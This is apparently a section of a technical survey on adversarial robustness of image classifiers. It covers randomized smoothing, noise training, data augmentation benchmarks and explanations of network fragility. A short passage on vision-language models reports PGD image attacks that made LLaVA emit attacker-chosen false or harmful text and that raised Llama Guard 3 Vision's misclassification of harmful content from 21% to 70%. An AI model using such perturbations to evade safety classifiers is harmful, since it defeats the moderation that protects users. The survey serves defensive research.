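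$$\tfrac12\,(f(x)-t)^2 \;+\; \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$$

The expansion also contains a curvature term, but Bishop showed that it vanishes at the minimum to the same order in σ. Training with small noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise but with a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the pixels. Bishop was studying accuracy on new data, almost two decades before the work on adversarial examples in image networks.

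The penalty makes the network's output less steep, which makes the network harder to attack, but it is very weak. With d pixel values, random noise changes the output by only about 1/√d as much as a perturbation of the same length along the gradient, as in the 3,072-weight example. The penalty is based on the square of the change caused by noise, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 3,072 times smaller than the square of the change along the gradient.

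The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For two classes and the cross-entropy loss, Bishop's result implies a penalty of (σ²/2) p(1 − p)‖∇a‖₂², where a is the network's score and p is the probability computed from it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 99%, so the penalty for a gradient of the same size is about 25 times smaller at 99%. Training with noise therefore does little to reduce the sensitivity of a network that already classifies the noisy images confidently.

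### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Bishop's approximation fails for strong noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a different approximation, which starts from the share of noisy copies that a network misclassifies.

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance D. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The noise crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for D gives

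$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The network classifies 99% of the noisy images correctly, but an attacker can cause an error with a change only one twenty-fourth as long as the typical noise vector.

By this formula, a network would need an error rate below about one in 3.5 million at σ = 0.1 to keep its nearest error beyond the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An error rate of 2.3% would be enough at σ = 0.25, and 16% at σ = 0.5. Stronger noise allows a higher error rate, but the target is harder to reach because the noise hides the object. A WideResNet that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, its test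 accuracy was 62.2%.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted line, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained with noise. The network that deviated most was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

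The formula is less accurate for single images, where it gets the general scale right but is unreliable as an estimate. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. (The error rate given for this image, 0.21% at σ = 0.04, would predict 0.115, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) For a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

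The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result that holds even if the boundary is not flat. At least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where μ is the error rate on those copies. For a classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is therefore at most 0.23. This bound applies to attacks that start from the noisy copies, and the clean image could be farther from an error. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, resists small perturbations by thresholding its pixels but is less accurate in noise than an ordinary network, scoring 78.2% at σ = 0.3 compared with 96.9%.

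Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to clean images as one should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy images. They found that training with noise improved robustness to small perturbations, but less than adversarial training did. They also tested several defences that earlier work had shown to rely on gradient masking, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in noise. Measuring accuracy in noise is therefore a quick extra check on a claimed defence, although the MNIST network would fail it despite being robust.

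### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the link between noise and distance into a guarantee. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a smaller radius of safety for the same kind of classifier. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network f, the base classifier, on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
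2. To classify an image, make many noisy copies with the same σ, run f on each one, and return the class with the most votes. If the vote is too close, abstain.
3. To certify the answer, use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes. From these, calculate a lower bound p on the true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is

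$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The more general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Step 4 uses the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to one class.

The proof bounds how fast the winner can lose votes when an attacker moves the image by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the winner a share p at the original image, the winner loses votes fastest under one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the move is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and under any other base classifier it is at least that large. The winner therefore keeps more than half the votes as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. With μ = 1 − p, the formula for R is the same as Ford and colleagues', but here it is proved for any base classifier, however its boundary curves.

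Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies of a photograph get the label "cat". The lower bound p is about 89.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.26, and the certified radius is 0.63. If 99,000 copies got that label, the radius would be about 1.15. If all of them did, it would be 1.9, because the true probability of "cat" could still be slightly below 1. For any σ, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is about 3.8σ.

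Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50:

| Noise level σ | Unmodified images | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

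More noise extends the radius but lowers accuracy on unmodified images. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs, because it needs only the network's predictions, while the others had to analyse the network's internal structure.

### The vote has the guarantee, not the network

The theorem applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image. It guarantees nothing about the base classifier's answer on the image without noise, because one point has no weight in a vote over random copies. The base classifier could be right on 99% of the copies around an attacked image and still be wrong on that image. A network that is trained with noise but run only once per image, as with any other augmentation, therefore has no certificate.

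Voting also adds nothing if the boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with two classes, the vote always agrees with the base classifier, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. In the 3,072-weight example, the cat image is 0.18 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, "cat" would win about 64% of the votes, and the certified radius would be 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.64), or 0.18.

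Without noise training, voting is usually worthless, because an ordinary network was not trained on heavily noisy images and classifies them badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an older smoothing method that uses Laplace noise and certifies changes in the ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7% with noise training and 10.6% without it, close to the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every image the same label.

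### Adversarial training of the vote

Noise training prepares a network better for the vote when it includes an attack. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) added one in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. At each step, the training program makes a few noisy copies of an image, averages the network's probabilities over them, and uses PGD or a similar attack to find one perturbation that lowers the averaged probability of the correct class. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

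The certification procedure stayed the same, so the gains came from better base classifiers. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 22% to 38%. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier instead of the average, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. Even where random noise works best, choosing the perturbation against the current model improves certified accuracy considerably.

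### Denoisers in front of ordinary classifiers

Another approach removes the noise before classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a specially trained denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and applied the vote to the combined model, so the classifier needs no noise training.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with an existing diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from photographs. Generating a picture takes many small denoising steps, but they used a single step, which was faster and made classification more accurate. They suggest that repeated steps destroy information because each one adds new noise. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed retraining.

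Their comparison for ImageNet includes these results, with each method's best noise level at each radius:

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Adversarial training of the vote (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Special denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 33% | 6% | not reported |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

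The diffusion method was also much more accurate on unmodified images, at 82.8% for the model in the first column. Part of its lead comes from large models and extra training data, which the earlier methods did not have. But at a radius of 3.0, Salman and colleagues' method is better by about seven points.

Most recent work builds on this design. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) finds that denoisers sometimes produce clean-looking images of the wrong class, so it fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images that seem to have kept their class. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on ImageNet and results up to 6.4 points higher than those of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

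*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) returns to adversarial training and applies it to the classifier behind the denoiser. It reports gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.75 and 1.0, and the best results to that date at both. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image, so that one system can do well at both small and large radii. These papers use different models and report their own results, so it is hard to say which method is best overall.

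### The cost of voting

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Classifying a photograph without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may be able to force abstentions by finding a perturbation within the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even.

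Diffusion models are large, which slows certification further. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying the 10,000 test images would take one card about two weeks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method treats the network as linear near each image, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' proof does not require.

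*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing method with deterministic guarantees, objects to the computation required and to the small chance that a certificate is wrong. The second objection is weaker. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error per certificate, and lowering it to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies would reduce the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

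### Weak guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm

A certificate from Gaussian noise covers a ball in the ℓ2 norm, while most attacks on image classifiers use an ℓ∞ budget. To cover every change that an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows, the certified radius must be at least ε√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 and the standard budget of 8/255, this minimum radius is about 1.74.

Few certificates reach that far. At a radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 24%, or 25% with extra training data. They report 10% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks, which is no better than giving every image the same label. The guarantee is useful only for much smaller budgets. At 2/255, a radius of 0.435, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the test images.

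The numbers at 8/255 are low partly because the certificate must also cover changes within the radius of 1.74 that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so attacks within the budget may still fail on some uncertified images. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound, so it is not directly comparable with AutoAttack scores.

Higher resolution does not increase the guaranteed ℓ∞ budget. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the certified radius, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes the extra noise. But √d also doubles, which cancels the gain. Guaranteeing a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet would take a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in either table.

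## Experiments on networks trained with augmentation alone

Researchers have attacked networks trained with most of the common kinds of data augmentation. A CIFAR-10 network trained with crops and flips misclassifies almost every attacked image at the standard budget of 8/255. At smaller budgets, some augmentations help a little and others make the network slightly easier to attack. The augmentations that help most against attacks help far more against common corruptions such as noise and fog.

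### Random noise on handwritten digits

A 2014 experiment compared random and adversarial changes more directly than most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST in four ways and attacked them using FGSM with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, every pixel moved by +0.25 or −0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
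| Random noise, every pixel moved by an amount between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The noise in the second row comes from almost the same set of patterns as the attack, because FGSM also moves each pixel up or down by exactly 0.25, except where the gradient is zero. But with 784 pixels, a random pattern almost never resembles the one FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues report only one result for each kind of noise, so the four-point difference between the two may be due to chance.

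FGSM is a weak attack, and a stronger one could only add errors, so the failure of the noise-trained networks is more convincing. Using a weak attack also makes the adversarially trained network's 17.9% error rate look better than it should. FGSM images computed on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network slightly more often, 19.6% of the time. A transferred attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of gradient masking, so PGD might well have found many more errors.

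### Crops and flips on photographs

Random crops and flips are so common on CIFAR-10 that "ordinary" training usually means training with augmentation alone. Mądry and colleagues' wide network, trained this way, had 3.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

The network's 3.5% accuracy under attack overstates its robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of the network from different random starting weights and computed seven-step PGD examples on it. The first network classified 0.0% of these correctly, compared with 4.1% of the examples computed on the first network itself with the same attack. An attacker who knows the training recipe and has the training data therefore doesn't need the network's weights.

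*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports a similar result for its own ordinarily trained Wide ResNet. The network had 94.16% clean accuracy, and PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 99.6% of the time.

### Seven augmentations at 2/255

An attack that reduces every network's accuracy to nearly zero can't show which augmentation is better. In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. They trained WideResNet-40-4 networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes.

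The baseline used only crops and flips. PixMix, the paper's proposed method, blends each photograph up to four times with altered copies of itself or with pictures from a separate collection, and keeps the photograph's label. The collection contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures optimised to strongly activate a particular neuron in a trained network.

All the numbers below are error rates, so lower is better. The corrupted images come from CIFAR versions of ImageNet-C.

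| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 4.4% | 26.4% | 91.3% | 21.3% | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 25.9% | 96.0% | 19.9% | 51.5% | 98.5% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 21.0% | 93.3% | 21.1% | 48.0% | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 26.5% | 92.1% | 20.3% | 51.5% | 97.0% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 22.2% | 95.1% | 19.6% | 47.0% | 98.1% |
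| AugMix | 4.3% | 12.4% | 86.8% | 20.6% | 35.4% | 95.6% |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% | 92.9% |

Networks trained with Cutout, Mixup, CutMix or AutoAugment all did worse under attack than networks trained with crops and flips. On both datasets, the Cutout and AutoAugment networks had the two lowest error rates on clean images and the two highest under PGD.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 8.7% to 17.9% with PixMix and to 13.2% with AugMix. The comparison may be slightly unfair to AugMix, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out its penalty for inconsistent predictions, which needs at least three times as much memory per batch.

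They did not include an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but results from elsewhere allow a rough comparison. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than twice PixMix's accuracy under a weaker attack at 2/255. The adversarially trained network should do at least as well at 2/255, because every change allowed at that budget is also allowed at 8/255.

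Hendrycks and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using the same seven kinds of augmentation and an eighth that redraws photographs in the style of other pictures. Attacks with a budget of 2/255, half the standard for ImageNet, reduced accuracy to zero for every method.

### The source of PixMix's gain

PixMix's improvement under attack depends on which pictures it mixes in. Hendrycks and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-100:

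| What the program mixes into each photograph | PGD error at 2/255 | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (crops and flips only) | 96.8% | 21.3% |
| Altered copies of the same photograph | 96.7% | 19.9% |
| FractalDB, an older set of black-and-white fractals | 98.2% | 20.3% |
| The new colour fractals | 95.5% | 20.3% |
| 300,000 random photographs | 94.7% | 19.6% |
| Feature visualisations | 91.5% | 21.5% |
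| Feature visualisations recomputed for the network in training | 90.6% | 21.1% |

Feature visualisations helped the most. Researchers usually make one by computing the gradient of a neuron's response with respect to the pixels and changing the picture to increase that response. Unlike the other pictures, such as fractals, they therefore contain information about what networks are sensitive to. Recomputing them for the network being trained lowered the error a little further. Like adversarial training, that version uses pixel gradients and the network's current weights.

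This interpretation fits the difference between random and worst-case changes, but the evidence for it is weak. The best two versions are less than a point apart, and random photographs, which involve no gradients, also helped slightly. Recomputing the visualisations made training much slower, and the network still misclassified nine out of ten attacked images.

### Gains on common corruptions

Augmentation reduces errors on common corruptions much more than errors under adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, PixMix lowered the error rate on corrupted images from 26.4% to 9.5%, a relative reduction of 64%, but lowered the error rate under PGD by only 10%. AugMix cut errors on corrupted images by 53% and errors under PGD by 5%.

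Training on a wide enough variety of random changes can prepare a network for image corruptions, because the corruptions are not tailored to the network. The benefit varies by corruption. ImageNet-C scores measure a network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100. PixMix lowered the score from 78 to 53 for Gaussian noise and from 75 to 53 for changes in contrast, but only from 81 to 77 for motion blur and from 90 to 88 for an effect like frosted glass. On a second ImageNet test set with ten other corruptions, the network trained with PixMix had an error rate of 44.3%, compared with 61.0% for the one trained with crops and flips.

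Clean accuracy and accuracy on corruptions do not always improve together. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021) write in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* that Cutout generally raises clean accuracy but doesn't ensure robustness to corruptions, while Gaussian noise over the whole image makes the network more robust but less accurate. Patch Gaussian combines the two methods by adding noise only inside a random square. In the experiments they review, it kept clean accuracy high and had the lowest error on corrupted images among several ways of combining the two.

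Adversarial training doesn't provide the same benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues include two adversarially trained ImageNet networks in their tests on corruptions:

| ImageNet training | Clean error | Average ImageNet-C score | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 23.9% | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 45.5% | 92.6 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget | 37.2% | 85.5 | 29.2 |

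Lower is better in every column. The adversarially trained networks did worse than the baseline on corrupted images, partly because they were much less accurate on clean ones. The flip score reflects how often a prediction changes between neighbouring frames as an image gradually changes, for example by shifting, tilting or blurring. The adversarially trained networks had the most stable predictions overall, but not when the brightness changed. A stable prediction can be wrong, so a low flip score alone does not justify recommending a network.

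### Mixup, standard transformations and generated images

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* compared three kinds of augmentation in more detail in 2020. It trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with three runs for each setting:

- Standard transformations: flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation.
- Mixup, without any crops or flips.
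- Images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce new pictures that resemble the training photographs. The word "adversarial" in their name refers to a contest between two networks during training and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.

In each setting, the probability of replacing a training image with an augmented one ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The attacks were PGD with 10 or 100 steps, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and ℓ∞ budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 (about 8/255, 13/255 and 26/255).

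Standard transformations gave the lowest clean error, 5.39% at best. Mixup also lowered it, but by less, and the GAN images made almost no difference. Under attack, the Mixup networks had the highest error rate in every comparison, while the networks trained with GAN images were among the least fragile.

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* concludes that standard transformations and GAN images provide some robustness. However, errors fell with more frequent use of standard transformations under attacks with ℓ∞ budgets, but rose under attacks with ℓ2 budgets and 100 steps. The differences between the three kinds of augmentation shrank as the attacks became stronger, because all the networks were failing.

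The paper also tested for fragility without using an attack, by drawing 1,000 random points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from each image and counting how often the prediction changed. The Mixup networks changed their predictions most often around test images, and they were also the easiest to attack. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' finding that networks that make more errors in random noise tend to have adversarial examples closer to the original images.

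The count is useful for ranking networks, but the paper goes too far in suggesting that it approximates the worst-case risk when images have many pixel values. The count averages over random directions, which are much less dangerous than the worst direction.

Another test estimated how much each training image raised or lowered the loss on particular test images. Mixup's blended images raised the loss on attacked test images more often than on clean ones. This fits the other results but doesn't explain why blending has that effect.

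### Favourable results for Mixup under FGSM

The original Mixup paper, by Hongyi Zhang and colleagues, reported that Mixup made networks more robust than ordinary training did. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* notes that this result, unlike its own, came from FGSM attacks and from networks trained with Mixup and standard transformations together.

Mixup improves accuracy on clean images. Lewy and Mańdziuk cite CIFAR-10 error rates from the original Mixup paper of 5.53% without Mixup and 4.28% with it. Blending each image with a similar one instead of a random one reduced the error less, to 4.98%.

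The FGSM results are much harder to interpret, because FGSM is unreliable even on a network with no defence. Mądry and colleagues' wide network, trained with crops and flips, had 32.7% accuracy under FGSM, 29 points more than under PGD. FGSM images computed on a separately trained copy lowered its accuracy to 21.3%, so there was a more damaging single step than the one FGSM found using the network's own gradient.

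A training method can raise accuracy under FGSM without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a network misclassifies an image after a move of 3/255 in the FGSM direction but classifies it correctly at 8/255. FGSM tests only the point at 8/255 and finds no error. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at the error on the way. If Mixup changes the shape of the loss so that this happens on more images, accuracy under FGSM rises while PGD attacks succeed as often as before.

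FGSM can even give a robust accuracy that no network could actually have. Mądry and colleagues mention a 2015 paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

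Both studies that attacked Mixup networks with PGD found no benefit. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, Mixup raised the error rate by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. These small differences don't show that Mixup is seriously harmful, but they make it hard to accept the FGSM result as evidence of protection against a capable attacker. Mixup may still help against an attacker limited to one step, but real attackers can take more steps.

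### The budget at which the gains disappear

One argument for augmentation is that some protection is better than none, especially when clean accuracy doesn't fall. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PixMix classified about one in six attacked images correctly, compared with one in eleven for a network trained with crops and flips, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

But the benefit is already small at a budget of 2/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to two of its 255 steps. People are very unlikely to notice such a change. At this budget, PixMix's advantage over crops and flips was 9.2 points on CIFAR-10, 3.9 on CIFAR-100 and zero on ImageNet, so any advantage on ImageNet at smaller budgets must disappear by 2/255.

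For CIFAR-10, the budget at which the advantage disappears is less certain, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not test PixMix at larger budgets. An ordinarily trained WideResNet has 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on RobustBench. To retain a useful advantage at that budget, PixMix would need much higher accuracy than its result at 2/255 suggests.

The advantage at 2/255 might also be smaller than it looks, because 20-step PGD, like the mild attack in *Beyond Accuracy*, may show differences between training methods that AutoAttack would not. Running AutoAttack on the PixMix and AugMix networks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would resolve most of this uncertainty.

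### Vision-language models

Plain CLIP scores 0.00% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. This matters beyond classification because many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP or a similar network to process the image.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model through a simple connecting layer. Llama 3.2 Vision has a more complex connection and a much larger training set. The researchers took 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard test, and ran white-box PGD on the photographs without changing the questions. The ℓ∞ budgets included 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 128/255.

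The attacks made both models less accurate. LLaVA was more accurate on the original photographs, but Llama lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at the larger budgets. Fox and colleagues suggest that differences in design and training may explain this.

The comparison between the models may be unreliable for several reasons. Llama had less accuracy to lose. A budget of 128/255 is also just large enough to turn any photograph uniformly grey, so a model that still answers correctly is either guessing from the question or benefiting from a failed attack. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any answer that contained a correct answer or formed part of one, so "no" would count as correct when the right answer was "snow".

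Neither experiment isolates the effect of data augmentation, because the models differ in many other ways. They also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Other work that Fox and colleagues review found the same weakness at smaller budgets:

- Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein could control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, with a budget of only 1/255.
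- Luke Bailey and colleagues made a version of LLaVA produce outputs they had chosen, including false information and harmful content. Their budgets ranged from 1/255 to 64/255, and all four kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.
- Rishika Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested several open models with PGD. Neither a higher image resolution nor a larger language model made them more robust, although some changes to the wording of the prompt helped slightly.

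Meta found a similar problem in Llama Guard 3 Vision, its model for detecting harmful requests and responses that involve images. According to Fox and colleagues, PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment and limits on image access in safety-critical applications.

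## Why networks trained on clean images are fragile

How much augmentation can help depends on why networks trained on clean images are fragile, and there are several competing explanations. More varied training images might cure the weakness if it were a kind of overfitting, but random crops and flips will leave most of it in place if it comes from faint patterns that really do predict the label.

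Szegedy's group originally thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered through the space of images. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) recounts an analogy with rational numbers. Every real number has a rational number close to it, but a number drawn at random from the number line has zero probability of being rational. The analogy doesn't explain why a network would have such pockets, and later work found that adversarial examples fill whole regions.

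### Linearity in high dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed this fragility on linearity, which lets thousands of invisible pixel changes add up to a large shift in the score. Modern networks are close to linear by design, since they use components such as ReLU to make training easier. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of FGSM, an attack that treats the network as linear. FGSM also works on models with no hidden layers. A softmax classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels, misclassified 99.9% of digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25.

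Linearity and a large number of pixels do not by themselves make a classifier fragile. According to Barati and colleagues, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin built a linear classifier without adversarial examples and showed that vulnerability to them need not grow with the number of dimensions. Suppose a classifier tells all-white images from all-black ones by adding up all 3,072 values, with white stored as 1 and black as −1. A white image scores 3,072, and an attacker who lowers every value by ε reduces the score by 3,072ε. The attacker needs an ε of 1 to bring the score to zero, however many pixels there are. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights, a tiny change was enough because the cat scored only 10m out of a possible 3,072m. Linearity explains how far an attack can move the score, but not why an ordinary photograph's score starts so close to zero.

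*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and the paper's algorithm finds every kink along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many kinks, so the two were not on the same piece. For ordinarily trained networks, a line in the FGSM direction passed through a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

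Kinks would matter little if the slopes on either side were similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the perturbed image. The original gradient differed from these by over 250% on average. They conclude that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

That is strong evidence against a literal reading of the linearity explanation, but a weaker reading is still possible. FGSM can raise the loss without an accurate gradient, as long as enough of the gradient's signs are correct. Another finding is harder to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation: adversarially trained networks were more linear, with as few as one-fifth as many linear pieces for the same change in input. GradAlign is consistent with this finding, since it prevents catastrophic overfitting by keeping nearby gradients similar. A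 network seems to be fragile when its output responds steeply to small input changes, which can be true of a linear function but doesn't have to be.

The linear account predicts that training on random changes does little good, and the MNIST networks trained on noise bear this out.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has changed every image for the worse:

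$$\text{useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images but stops predicting it reliably when an adversary makes small changes to the image. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using such features, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label. If a texture invisible to people predicts "cat" as well as ears and a tail do, it is just as useful for reducing the loss.

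Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments. In each, they changed the training images and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way.

#### Training on a robust network's features

The first experiment tries to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
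3. Change the second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to x.
4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images without any attack, and test it on the original test set.

The rebuilt image should contain whatever the robust network uses to recognise x. Any other features come from the randomly chosen starting image, so they shouldn't predict the new label. A control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

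| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

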